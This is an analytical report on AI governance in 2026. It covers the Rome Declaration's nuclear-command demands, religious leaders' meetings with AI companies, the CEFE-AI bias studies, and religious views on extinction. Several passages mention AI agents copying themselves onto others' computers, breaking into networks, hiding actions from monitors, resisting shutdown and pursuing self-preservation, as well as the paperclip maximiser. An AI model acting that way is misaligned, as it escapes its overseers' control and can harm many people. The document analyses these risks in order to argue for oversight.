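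The participants based their case on a comparison with the 1940s. They wrote that the world had a chance to avoid living under the threat of nuclear weapons, and "we failed". They see a similar danger in AI and want governments to act before the race becomes entrenched. The comparison fits the race well, because in both cases each competitor fears what a rival will do if it gets there first. It is less helpful for working out how to control AI. A bomb has few peaceful uses, and its material is scarce enough for inspectors to count. A frontier model may help with both medical research and cyberattacks, and anyone who steals it can copy it. AI may therefore be harder to control than uranium was, though its usefulness also gives companies and governments benefits to share.

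### How AI in nuclear command could start a war by accident

Nuclear command is the chain of sensors and people that runs from detecting an attack to firing back. Satellites and radars detect signs of a launch, analysts judge whether the signs are real, and advisers brief the head of state, who decides how to respond. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. After detection and briefing, the leader may have only minutes left to decide. A country with a launch-on-warning policy plans to fire in those minutes, before the incoming warheads can destroy its missiles on the ground.

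Suppose two nuclear powers are in a tense dispute at sea. Both use AI to track ships, jam signals and choose targets, and each side's systems react to the other's faster than officers can follow. According to Pugwash, speakers at the assembly called this escalation at "machine speed". By the time the two leaders hear about the clash, their forces may already have sunk a ship or disabled a missile-warning satellite, and each leader now expects something worse.

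Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet system reported a handful of American missiles when its satellites had probably detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with so few missiles. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, but its developers would have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train it on. They would have to rely on simulations and exercises, and they could not be confident about how it would handle an event that nobody had thought to simulate.

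Even a very accurate system would mostly raise false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Imagine one that detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on only one peaceful day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, the probability that a given alarm is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01.

About 99 alarms in 100 would be false, but a leader who had heard only that the system was "99 percent accurate" might believe that nearly all of them were real.

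An attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm is more credible. If the leader puts the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred, the probability that the alarm is real rises to about 91 percent. But that figure depends on the leader's estimate, which someone could inflate without touching the nuclear system, by forging a video of an enemy general ordering a strike or faking reports of troop movements. An ordinary false alarm would then look convincing. The participants mentioned both cyberattacks and AI-enabled information warfare. The second danger is easier to overlook because better security around the missiles would not prevent it.

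A hacker could also insert a false launch into the sensor data. Warning centres can guard against this by waiting until two different kinds of sensor, such as a satellite and a radar, show the same launch. This safeguard is weaker if a single AI model interprets both, because the same mistake can affect both readings and look like independent confirmation.

The leader at the end of the chain sees a warning with a high confidence score and has a few minutes to decide. She is free to refuse, but she can't check how the system combined thousands of readings. If the warning is false and she orders a launch, the war is an accident even though a human being made the final decision.

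AI could make the same chain safer. Software that doesn't tire and recognises a false alarm in seconds would give the leader more time to think. The risk falls if the armed forces use that time to check the warning, but if they use it to plan faster strikes, their rivals have to assume that they will get less notice, and may prepare to launch sooner. The participants described only the bad outcome, in which AI leaves little time for human judgement or replaces it. It would have been fairer to acknowledge both possibilities, though caution is reasonable when a single error could kill millions of people.

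Nobody in this story loses control of an AI system. The software does what its operators ask, and they could switch it off at any moment, but they leave it on because they believe its output. The usual remedies for loss of control, such as a dependable way to shut the system down, would not have prevented the war. A slower launch procedure might have, but it would not help a company whose AI agent had copied itself onto other people's computers.

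The participants asked nuclear states to make their forces less vulnerable to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI", which covers both dangers. An enemy's hackers might misuse AI to do this, but the wording also covers an AI agent that breaks into a military network without being told to. After the attack on Hugging Face that July, it was no longer far-fetched for planners to consider this second possibility, although a company's servers are presumably much easier to break into than a nuclear command system.

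### What the nuclear demands would change

The participants' best-known demand is that no automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments can accept this quite easily. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 Xi said AI must be "always under human control", as ABC News reported. A binding rule for every nuclear power would do more, but it still would not prevent the accident described above, in which a person makes the final decision on bad information.

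The one serious argument for letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is that it could reduce the pressure on a leader to launch early. A leader who fears that a surprise attack will kill her before she can respond could wait if an automatic system guaranteed retaliation after her death. But the system would have to recognise a nuclear attack correctly with nobody left to question it, and a mistake could start the war it was meant to deter. Submarines that can survive an attack, with crews who can wait for orders, offer much of the same reassurance without that danger.

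The second demand is for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. This covers more than the final decision, so it addresses the real problem more directly. But "reckless" is vague enough that a government could call its own warning software careful and only its rival's reckless. Compliance would also be very hard for inspectors to verify, since few secrets are more closely guarded than the software that warns of a nuclear attack.

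The demand could have been more precise about what AI may do. A rule might, for example, allow AI to flag possible launches but require analysts to confirm each one from the raw data of two separate sensors. This would preserve some of the benefit of AI and make "meaningful" testable. The joint civil society statement on military AI that the World Council of Churches signed in June 2026 addressed the steps before a strike more directly by calling on states to stop using AI in kill chains altogether. But it covered military targeting in general, and many states would reject so broad a rule.

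The third measure is a fail-safe review, in which a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways an error or an intruder could cause a launch. Each nuclear state could begin one on its own, without a treaty and without revealing anything to a rival. But a government might do the review badly or ignore the results, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

The most useful requests for preventing an accident come late in the declaration, under nuclear disarmament, and don't mention AI. The participants asked states to extend the time for decisions, lower alert levels and move away from launch on warning. With a day to decide, a leader could wait to see whether any warheads landed, so a false alarm wouldn't have to lead to a launch, whether AI or sunlight caused it. But if the attack is real, a country that waits may lose missiles on the ground. That risk makes the request harder to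 accept for a country that depends on missiles in fixed silos than for one with submarines at sea.

They also wanted stronger crisis communications. When Trump and Xi met in September, they agreed to explore a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that affect national security, according to ABC News. Such a channel could let one government tell another that a strange signal came from a malfunction. It would help only if the receiving government believed the message, and a government planning a surprise attack would also have reason to send that message.

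Beyond these steps, the participants called for the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period. The Hiroshima Appeal had already called for total abolition, but without the intermediate steps. The participants argue that security cannot rest "indefinitely" on mutual destruction. Defenders of nuclear deterrence say that fear of retaliation has prevented nuclear war for eight decades, but even a small annual risk accumulates. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one war in 80 years would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be about 8 percent. Nobody knows the true figure, but any constant annual risk above zero makes war nearly certain over a long enough period. AI could raise or lower the annual risk. Elimination would bring the risk of launch close to zero, if states could verify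 it and nobody secretly rearmed.

### Self-improving AI and the means to halt it

On loss of control, the participants demanded that no organisation start, and no government permit, fully automated recursive self-improvement "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". This is a more practical red line than the one Jewish and Christian leaders drew in Rome nine months earlier, because developers should know whether people still take part in designing the next model, even though they may not know whether the model they are training will turn out to be superintelligent. The participants also addressed companies and governments separately, so an executive can't reply that only humanity as a whole can agree to the rule.

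The July rule is also a weaker red line. The leaders in Rome opposed superintelligence until people agreed that it was safe, controllable and wanted. The July rule would let a company automate its AI research completely, and perhaps reach superintelligence that way, without giving the public a say, as long as the company could watch the process and stop it.

Another problem is that the rule covers only "fully-automated" AI research. If AI systems proposed, programmed and tested every improvement to the next model, and one engineer clicked "approve" each evening, the process wouldn't be fully automated and the rule wouldn't apply. Yet the engineer might understand no more than an officer who approves a target every few seconds. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced the same problem and responded by insisting on meaningful human control. The Rome Declaration uses that phrase for nuclear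 weapons but not for AI research, where it would have covered this case.

A company would also find it hard to show that it can monitor and halt such a system. A record of what the system did isn't enough, because each new generation may work in ways that the engineers who built the first one don't understand. The flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, and those agents were not redesigning themselves. A company could test its off switch on today's model, but the switch also has to work on a later model that no person designed. A cautious reading of the rule would require the process to stop after each generation so that people could test the controls again. These stops would remove much of the speed that makes automation attractive. That slowdown may be the best argument for the stops as a safety measure and the main reason a company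 would resist them.

### A coordinated slowdown

The participants called on governments, corporations and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". They were asking for the means to slow down, such as verification and evaluations, which could all be put in place without a slowdown ever happening. They set no date for a slowdown, named no event that should start it, and proposed no limit on the pace of development. The developers and executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar request later that month.

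The argument for starting with a way to verify compliance is that a slowdown is hard to achieve through promises. Two companies may both prefer a slower pace and still race because each suspects the other would break its word. Verification helps by letting each see what the other is doing.

Some of this is feasible. Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could check roughly how much computing power a company has, and perhaps how much it devotes to training. They would find it harder to detect a new method that produces a better model with the same computers. Evaluations would partly make up for this by measuring what each finished model can do. The participants wanted both internal and external evaluations, but rivals would have to rely mostly on the external ones because they have little reason to trust a company's tests of its own model.

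A company or country that is behind may fear that a slowdown will lock in its rival's lead. The participants didn't address this fear in their passage on the slowdown, but elsewhere they proposed benefit-sharing mechanisms that could ease it. A country that was sure of access to new medicines and other products of frontier AI would lose less by agreeing not to race for them. The two proposals work better together, so a future draft should probably join them.

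Critics of a slowdown can point out that more people will die if it delays cures that AI would have produced. The participants can't dismiss this objection, because they too want AI to speed up medical progress. Whether the delay is justified depends on how people use the extra time. If researchers spend a year learning how to halt a self-improving system, they may prevent a disaster far more harmful than the delay, but if companies spend it stockpiling chips and then train the same untested models, patients will have waited without any gain in safety. The declaration would be stronger if it tied the slowdown to the rule on self-improvement, for example by asking companies to go slowly until outside evaluators had confirmed that the means of halting a self-improving system worked.

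Slowing AI faces a large political obstacle in the United States. ABC News reported that Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" by his opponents and wants the country to stay ahead of China. A slowdown without American companies would exclude many of the leading developers.

### Whether the declaration is an interfaith statement

Religious leaders attended the assembly, and the participants as a whole adopted the text. If those leaders included, say, a Catholic bishop and an imam who both accepted it, the declaration arguably meets the definition, because representatives of two religions adopted it together. The participants also cited the pope's call for an "unarmed and disarming peace", which they described as "invoking values shared across religious traditions". They met on Vatican land and praised the encyclical by name.

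The case against counting the Rome Declaration as an interfaith statement is stronger. The definition requires representatives, and a religious leader who attends a conference of laureates and nuclear experts may be speaking only for himself. Without a list of signatories, nobody can check which religions took part or ask their leaders whether they stand by the text. The argument is also almost entirely secular. The Rome Declaration makes no claim about God or creation, and it ends with a line from Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, who appealed in 1955 "as human beings to human beings". Religious people and atheists can both accept all of it, and atheists probably wrote some of it.

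The Rome Declaration is therefore better evidence of what scientists and arms-control experts want than of what religions agree on. A published list with named leaders signing for several faiths would change that. The Hiroshima Appeal is the better source for a joint religious position on AI in nuclear command, though it leaves governments to work out what to do.

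## What religious leaders discussed with AI companies and governments in 2026

In 2026 AI companies asked religious leaders how their models should behave. There is little sign that the companies wanted religious advice on whether anyone should build more capable models, or how fast. A company could follow all of a rabbi's advice on how a chatbot should answer a grieving widow and still train its next model on any schedule it chose. Religious leaders also prepared advice for governments that year, but it was mostly about weapons, children and religious freedom.

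### The Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York

Anthropic and OpenAI sent representatives to New York at the end of April for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant, a project to agree on moral principles for AI companies. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities convened the roundtable. Since 2018 the alliance has involved religious leaders in work on extremism, human trafficking and child protection, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. The alliance's partner is Joanna Shields, who worked at Google and Facebook before entering British politics.

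IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists Bahá'í, Sikh, Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish and Muslim participants alongside several kinds of Christian, and secular groups such as the Center for Humane Technology. The article largely follows the organisers' view of the event, so it is a fair guide to the agenda but not to how well the day went. The organisers wanted to discuss what happens when people go to AI for advice, comfort and moral judgement, what developers owe those people, and how old moral traditions can inform a technology that changes so quickly. The agenda did not steer discussion towards loss of control, though someone worried about it could have raised it.

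The participants adopted no text, so there is nothing to rate on the four-level scale. They also met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The public would not necessarily know if anybody talked about halting a dangerous model. On the record, Shields told the news agency AP that she wanted an eventual "set of norms or principles" for companies to follow. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis warned that "religious communities see priorities differently". Neither mentioned superintelligence or loss of control in the remarks AP quoted.

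Shields argued that religious leaders should have a voice partly because "regulation can't keep up with this". That may be true, but it isn't clear that negotiating a covenant would be faster than passing a law, since the organisers planned further meetings in Beijing, Bengaluru, Nairobi, Paris and Singapore before a final summit in Abu Dhabi.

### What the companies wanted advice about

In a May post, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, Anthropic reported talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It hoped the talks would inform the constitution of its model Claude (a document that describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude), the values it trains Claude to have, and the behaviours it tests for. These aims all concern what kind of model Claude should be, a subject Anthropic calls "moral formation".

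Anthropic also wanted to tell participants what it knew about frontier AI and its dangers, and it planned later talks on work, institutions and the distribution of power. The last topic is closer to the question of who should build these systems. But in the post, Anthropic did not ask participants whether it should take the risks it planned to explain, or invite anyone to advise on when it should train a more capable model.

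OpenAI has said less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, according to Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*. His remark also concerns how a model responds to its users.

Anthropic's meetings seem to have covered a wide range of topics. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at the University of Notre Dame, attended one with Christians of several denominations. Staff explained the models in lay terms, and the visitors then responded on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should learn to read with a chatbot. beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development* quotes a participant in a meeting with Christian leaders who described a disagreement among the staff. Some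 did not want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed a moral duty, while others found this framework unhelpful. What people might owe to a machine is a serious question, but it is separate from whether they could switch the machine off.

One experiment suggests that advice about behaviour can be relevant to loss of control. In a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, participants kept returning to the idea of a mentor whom people can turn to when they are under pressure to act against their values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

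This result is modestly encouraging. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from pausing, and outsiders have not checked the result. The idea also came from specialists in character, so it is only loosely a product of religious advice. A reminder can work only on a model that already has decent commitments. Even if it cut the rate of dangerous actions by nine tenths, someone would still have to decide whether the remaining rate was low enough to release the model or start training a stronger one.

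Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told AP that the companies' talks with religious leaders treat the building of AI as a given, when people need to ask "whether we want to be building these things at all". Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the efforts a distraction at best. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, saw some public relations in them, but also earnest questioning by some people in the companies.

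Baker is right about what the companies asked, but a religious leader who agrees to discuss Claude's character can still oppose the next model. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the launch of the encyclical in which Pope Leo called for slower development, and said that the moral questions AI raises are "not questions a lab can answer". The pope had raised the question of pace without waiting for a company to ask. The greater risk is that leaders who value their access will stop raising it.

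### Whether religion can supply principles for a model

The anthropologist Webb Keane has a different objection, which would apply even if the companies were entirely sincere. He told AP, in a report carried by Business Standard, that believers live their religion in "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways, through ritual and relationships as much as doctrine, although people conventionally think of religion "as a rule book". A company that tries to extract moral principles from religions will therefore do best with those that resemble rule books, which in Keane's view are the Abrahamic religions (Judaism, Christianity and Islam), and will distort those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

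Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, says the list of religions is partly a European invention. The people who practised what Westerners call Hinduism and Buddhism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, argues that a living tradition absorbs outside ideas slowly and in its own way, whereas AI often mixes everything up "and therefore makes sense of none of it".

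Altman's weighted average is very vulnerable to this criticism. Jains avoid meat altogether, and many Muslims sacrifice a sheep at Eid al-Adha. An average of the two might be to eat a little meat on special occasions, which neither religion teaches.

Sullivan's account comes closest to a reply from a participant. She was impressed by how rigorously Anthropic's staff engaged with religion, more so than at other companies, and compared the culture to that of a good college campus. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to align Claude with any one tradition and was looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". This partly answers Keane, because character is not a set of rules and traditions do know a lot about how people acquire it. But Sullivan was describing the conversation, and Keane is worried about how much of it remains after engineers turn it into training.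 The mentor experiment shows the difficulty, because a human mentor knows the person and can be disappointed in them, while the version Claude received was a short piece of text.

Keane's objection is strongest against using religion to shape a model's behaviour and much weaker against a joint red line. A Buddhist and a Baptist can agree, for entirely different reasons, that nobody should build a machine that people cannot stop, and engineers can act on that agreement without extracting anything from either tradition.

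### The Athens summit

Religious leaders met in Athens on 26 May, the day after the pope presented his encyclical. The American Security Foundation, which had organised the Rome summit of October 2025, sponsored the event. The foundation's executive director, Meredith Potter, wanted religious leaders to press developers to reflect the good that religion and ethics do in the world, according to the Latter-day Saint newspaper Church News. Evangelical, Jewish, Greek Orthodox and Catholic leaders took part, a narrower range of religions than in New York.

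The religious leaders reaffirmed the 2025 joint statement, so its red line at superintelligence formally remains in place. According to the National Association of Evangelicals, they closed with a shared vision of AI that improves education and cures disease.

In the opening speech, Elder Gerrit Gong acknowledged that AI might equal or surpass people at many cognitive tasks within two to five years. He concluded that the world needs "pluralistic faith-and-ethics AI evaluation benchmarks" and AI with a moral compass. That is a surprisingly mild response to such a forecast, especially at a meeting that was reaffirming that red line. He said that AI would fall short of its potential until people made it as moral as it is powerful, which leaves open whether they should delay making it more powerful until it is more moral.

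One of Gong's five design principles comes much closer to addressing loss of control. He wanted developers to reduce AI's tendencies towards "will-to-power", deceit and self-preservation, among other faults. A system that tries to preserve itself has a reason to resist being switched off, so a newcomer could learn something about the risk from this principle. It would count as a requested measure in a joint statement, but Gong was speaking only for himself or at most his church. Another principle, preserving the human ability to pause before decisions, is evidently about the people who use AI, not a pause in its development.

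### What the Athens studies measured

The four-university project that Gong had presented in Rome released three studies at the summit under the name Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Baylor's Paul Martens told Deseret News (2026) that the studies were meant to find out whether AI treats religion "accurately, fairly and respectfully".

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models mention religion when it might help. Most of the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations, and religious groups contributed others. The questions did not mention religion and covered topics such as saving a marriage after infidelity and whether friends may lie to each other. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the answers, giving full marks for any mention of a religion, a religious practice (even meditation) or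 a religious leader. The researchers also asked 1,125 US adults whether they expected religion to come up in answers to such questions.

The gap was large. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives these figures:

| Topic | People expected religion in the answer | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% |

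These numbers probably overstate the problem. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where models fell furthest short of what people expected, so the gap across all 343 must be smaller. People may also expect a mention of religion without wanting one. Still, a score of 5 percent is striking for such a low standard. The researchers tested 27 models, although America Magazine (2026) reported 14, which according to Axios is the number in the published results.

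*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI models advise people considering conversion. A simulated user told the model that they had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted its thoughts. The researchers tested 20 models on all 182 possible changes from one to another of 14 religious identities, including atheist and agnostic, and collected 3,640 answers. GPT 5.4 scored each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people checked a sample of 28 answers, and GPT 5.4's score was within a point of the human consensus in 88 percent of the comparisons.

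For each religion *r*, the researchers averaged the scores for joining it (J) and for leaving it (L), and then measured a model's asymmetry across all 14:

Asymmetry = (1/14) × Σ |Jᵣ − Lᵣ|

If a model's answers averaged 5 for joining Catholicism and 3 for leaving it, Catholicism would contribute a difference of 2 to the model's score. A model that encouraged every conversion equally would score zero, because it would treat joining and leaving alike. None of the 20 models scored zero. On average, they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 was the least even-handed. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion in general.

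Israelsen and colleagues do not say whether this amounts to bias. Some religions do not accept new members, and a model that warns a user about this is being accurate. CEFE-AI (2026) was less cautious, using the heading "Conversion Bias" in its slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a later work from September, addresses the harder question of whether AI advice upholds or undermines the faith a user professes.

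### Why fairness to believers is a separate concern

A model could get perfect results on both tests, suggesting an imam or a priest when that would help and treating every conversion alike, and still help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to another server when an engineer tried to shut it down. A model that never mentioned God but always accepted correction would be safe in that one respect, though unfair to believers.

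The remedies also differ. A developer can retrain an unfair model, run the 150 questions again to see whether the answers have improved, and try again if they haven't. Loss of control is frightening largely because there may be no chance to try again. A developer could also fix the unfairness while building ever more capable models, so a campaign for fairness gives nobody a reason to slow down.

The concern still matters. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users slightly discourages people from joining one religion, that religion could end up with many fewer members without anyone intending it, and its leaders are the natural people to complain.

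The two concerns overlap in one respect, because both involve traits that developers did not choose. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models, and suggest that the models' tendency to leave out religion emerged unintentionally from training. Researchers who worry about loss of control also fear unintended traits that developers do not notice until later. The Athens studies describe a mild example, but the accounts of the summit give no sign that anyone there made the connection.

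### Advice to governments

In 2026 the G20 Interfaith Forum, which brings religious views to the G20 major economies, produced its first formal policy document on AI, *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026). Richardson wrote it with John Havens of the engineering body IEEE and William Jones of the Future of Life Institute. Members of many traditions, from Orthodox Christianity to Buddhism, contributed. The draft is dated 9 May but describes the encyclical that the pope presented on 25 May, so someone evidently revised it later. The forum prepared it for a meeting at Georgetown University on 26 May and planned another revision for its annual gathering in Salt Lake City in October.

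The drafters wanted a constructive dialogue with the Trump administration, which held the G20 presidency and had made AI innovation a priority. They recommended that governments protect religious freedom, deny AI systems legal personhood, set up a task force on children's well-being and ban the development of autonomous weapons. They advised religious communities to teach AI literacy and to build benchmarks that test how models describe each tradition.

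The paper's background pages discuss much greater dangers. They describe a race towards AGI, quote Vatican theologians on self-improving systems, and report that Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders supported the Future of Life Institute's call to ban uncontrollable superintelligence. None of this led to a recommendation, even though one of the lead writers works for that institute. The omission is odd because the paper calls for developers to verify that a system benefits young people and is safe for them before deploying it widely, and one more sentence could have set a similar rule for AGI.

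Religions for Peace, a global network of interreligious councils, put AI on the agenda of its International Council meeting of 23 to 25 June. The network's *Marrying Wisdom to Action* (2026) is a preview of that meeting, not a text the Council adopted, so its ratings below reflect only the organisers' thinking.

| Risk | G20 Interfaith Forum draft | Religions for Peace preview |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Measure requested | Named |
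| Autonomous weapons | Measure requested | Measure requested |
| Nuclear war | General wording | General wording |
| Superintelligence | Named | Silent |
| Loss of control | Named | General wording |
| Extinction | General wording | Silent |

All four of the network's objectives concern weapons and security: a shared ethical foundation on AI-enabled weapons, influence on policy, a public campaign, and closer links between disarmament and the governance of new technology. This focus fits the network's past work on nuclear disarmament and what governments were discussing. On 12 June the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) held its own meeting in Geneva on the ethics of military AI, according to its *Inter-faith dialogue on artificial intelligence, security and ethics* (2026).

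Rabbi David Rosen, a co-president of Religions for Peace, said in the preview that ethics is always catching up with technology because profit drives technology. He wanted religious leaders to get involved early, before people become "too intoxicated by the tools" to listen. He also admitted that the network had "not been particularly good at marrying our wisdom to political action".

The preview mentions that in April Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because the company judged it too dangerous. This is the one fact in the document that could have led to a discussion of frontier AI, but the document moves directly to the worry that AI is making people think less. None of the four objectives covers what religious leaders at the Council should ask of such a developer.

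## Religious ideas that favour or hinder talk of human extinction

Signatories of interfaith statements may leave out human extinction because their beliefs make it seem impossible or unimportant. Some religious writers reason this way, but others reach the opposite conclusion, sometimes from the same scriptures. It may also be that nobody raised the subject. The best evidence on this comes from *Resilience, Religion and Robots* (Fenton and Shannahan, 2026), which draws on interviews with 28 religious leaders in Britain about AI.

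### Trust that God governs history

In *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, Akash Katir (2026), a Hindu writer in California, imagines autonomous weapons escalating a war within minutes and terrorists using AI to design a contagious bioweapon. But he calls such a catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because he believes the Gods guide souls towards enlightenment and steer events on Earth, like captains keeping a ship clear of icebergs.

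The argument assumes that the Gods can prevent humanity's destruction and that they will. Many believers accept that the Gods have the power, but it is harder to be sure they will use it, since they have not prevented famines and wars that killed tens of millions. Katir could reply that extinction is different because it would leave no human lives in which souls could progress. But he also reassures readers that people responded to the atomic bomb with treaties and institutions. If the Gods protect humanity through treaties, people would still have to negotiate one for AI.

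Christians can make a stricter version of the argument from the Nicene Creed, which says that Christ will come again to judge the living and the dead. If he is to judge the living, some people must be alive when he comes, so if God keeps his promises, humanity cannot die out first. The conclusion follows, but it guarantees only that some people will survive. Someone who accepts every premise can therefore rule out extinction and still have good reason to fear a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that killed 99 percent of humanity and left about 80 million people alive.

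The promise also doesn't excuse believers from taking precautions. In Matthew's Gospel the devil invites Jesus to jump from the temple, quoting a psalm in which angels catch whoever falls. Jesus refuses, because people should not put God to the test. A Christian could argue that training an AI system nobody knows how to stop, and trusting God to prevent a disaster, would also put God to the test.

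Popular Christian writing often treats hope as a substitute for such precautions. Fox News' *Christians shouldn't fear AI, should partner with it* tells believers that they needn't join a "frenzy of worry", because faith gives them a foundation of hope. It also says that AI has a long way to go to reach human-like general intelligence, but that is an engineering forecast, which faith cannot support. *Should Christians be scared of AI?*, from the evangelical website Compelling Truth, also answers fear with God's sovereignty, but it recommends discernment as well. That is more sensible, since people can trust God and still take precautions.

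### The belief that a machine is always a tool

Many religious writers hold that only a person can act in the full sense. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* says that only the human being is truly a moral agent. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of science and religion who also trained in computer science, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Religion and Foreign Policy Webinar* that machines cannot be held accountable.

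This reasoning makes it easy to leave out loss of control. If only moral agents act, and AI is not one, then whatever an AI system does is really something a person did with it. The danger would then come entirely from bad or careless users, and the remedy would be better ethics.

An AI system does not need a soul or moral agency to cause harm. It only has to pursue some objective effectively in a way that people fail to stop. The influenza virus of 1918 had no soul and decided nothing, yet it killed tens of millions of people. *The Rise of AI*, a United Church of God magazine article, describes four possible futures. One is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would kill everyone, without being wicked, by turning everything it can reach into them.

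The belief that AI is a tool leaves room for talk of extinction but turns attention towards misuse. *Antiqua et nova* itself reports researchers' concern that AI in weapons could threaten humanity's survival. Herzfeld said that people could use the technology "to destroy ourselves and each other", and she wanted humans kept in charge partly because AI moves faster than they can think. According to an opinion piece in Premier Christianity, AI could lead to extinction "in evil human hands". Readers who consider only misuse will overlook the possibility that well-meaning developers lose control of AI.

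### Worlds that end and begin again

People who believe that another world always follows may see the end of this one as less final than secular people do. In the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, Krishna describes beings emerging at the start of each day of Brahma, the creator god, and dissolving at nightfall. That day traditionally lasts 4.32 billion years. The Aggañña Sutta, an early Buddhist text, also describes a world that contracts and then forms again.

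The same reasoning would excuse murder, since the victim was going to die eventually and will be reborn. Hindus and Buddhists reject that conclusion for one victim, so they have no reason to accept it for eight billion. A dissolution due in billions of years is also no reason to be relaxed about one in this century.

Belief in rebirth can give people a selfish reason, which secular readers lack, to care whether humans can still live on Earth in the future. Katir writes that most of his readers will see the world 50 or even 500 years from now, because they will be reincarnated.

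Buddhists have a further reason to value humanity's survival. In the Chiggala Sutta, the Buddha compares the chance of being born human to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its neck through a yoke drifting on the sea. Buddhists traditionally consider a human life the best opportunity for awakening, so extinction would take that opportunity away from countless beings. The American philosopher Peter Hershock, who writes on Buddhism and technology, calls the existential risks of superintelligence undeniable in the announcement of a talk, *Existential Risk or Evolutionary Opportunity?*, and hopes to turn them into "evolutionary opportunities". But he also worries about AI succeeding, and in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (2025) he warns against promised utopias of nearly effortless satisfaction, which a perfectly controllable AI might deliver.

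### Powerful beings who need not be enemies

Ammar Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, objects in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) to the assumption that a powerful new intelligence must be a threat. He argues that many cultures tell of powerful non-human or superhuman figures who arrive, play their part and then change or withdraw. His examples include the Mahdi and the Dajjal in Islamic accounts of the end of history, and the spirits of many African and Indigenous American traditions, with whom people have mutual obligations. He adds that Confucians believe power must fit within a moral order but is not dangerous in itself.

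This fairly corrects anyone who thinks fear is the only natural response. But the Dajjal is a poor example, because in Muslim tradition he is the great deceiver, and many Muslims ask God in their daily prayers to protect them from him. Younas also cites the dinosaurs to show that powerful forms of life can come and go without a "moral apocalypse", but people worried about extinction fear that humanity will be the species that goes.

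The larger problem with Younas's argument is that the worry about AI doesn't depend on hostility. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is dangerous without being anyone's enemy. People who share mutual obligations with a spirit expect it to keep its side, whereas a developer has to find out whether an AI system will do so. Younas concedes that there are legitimate risks, and his argument is a better reason to question a tone of dread than to believe the danger is small.

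Some Christians ask whether humanity is meant to last in its present form. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, said in the same webinar as Herzfeld that she does not consider people as they are now "the final end of evolution". She did not conclude that replacement by machines would be the next stage, and a successor that has killed everyone is very different from descendants who have gradually changed. Delio said technological development needs to slow down, and she wanted religions to help people consider its impact on future generations.

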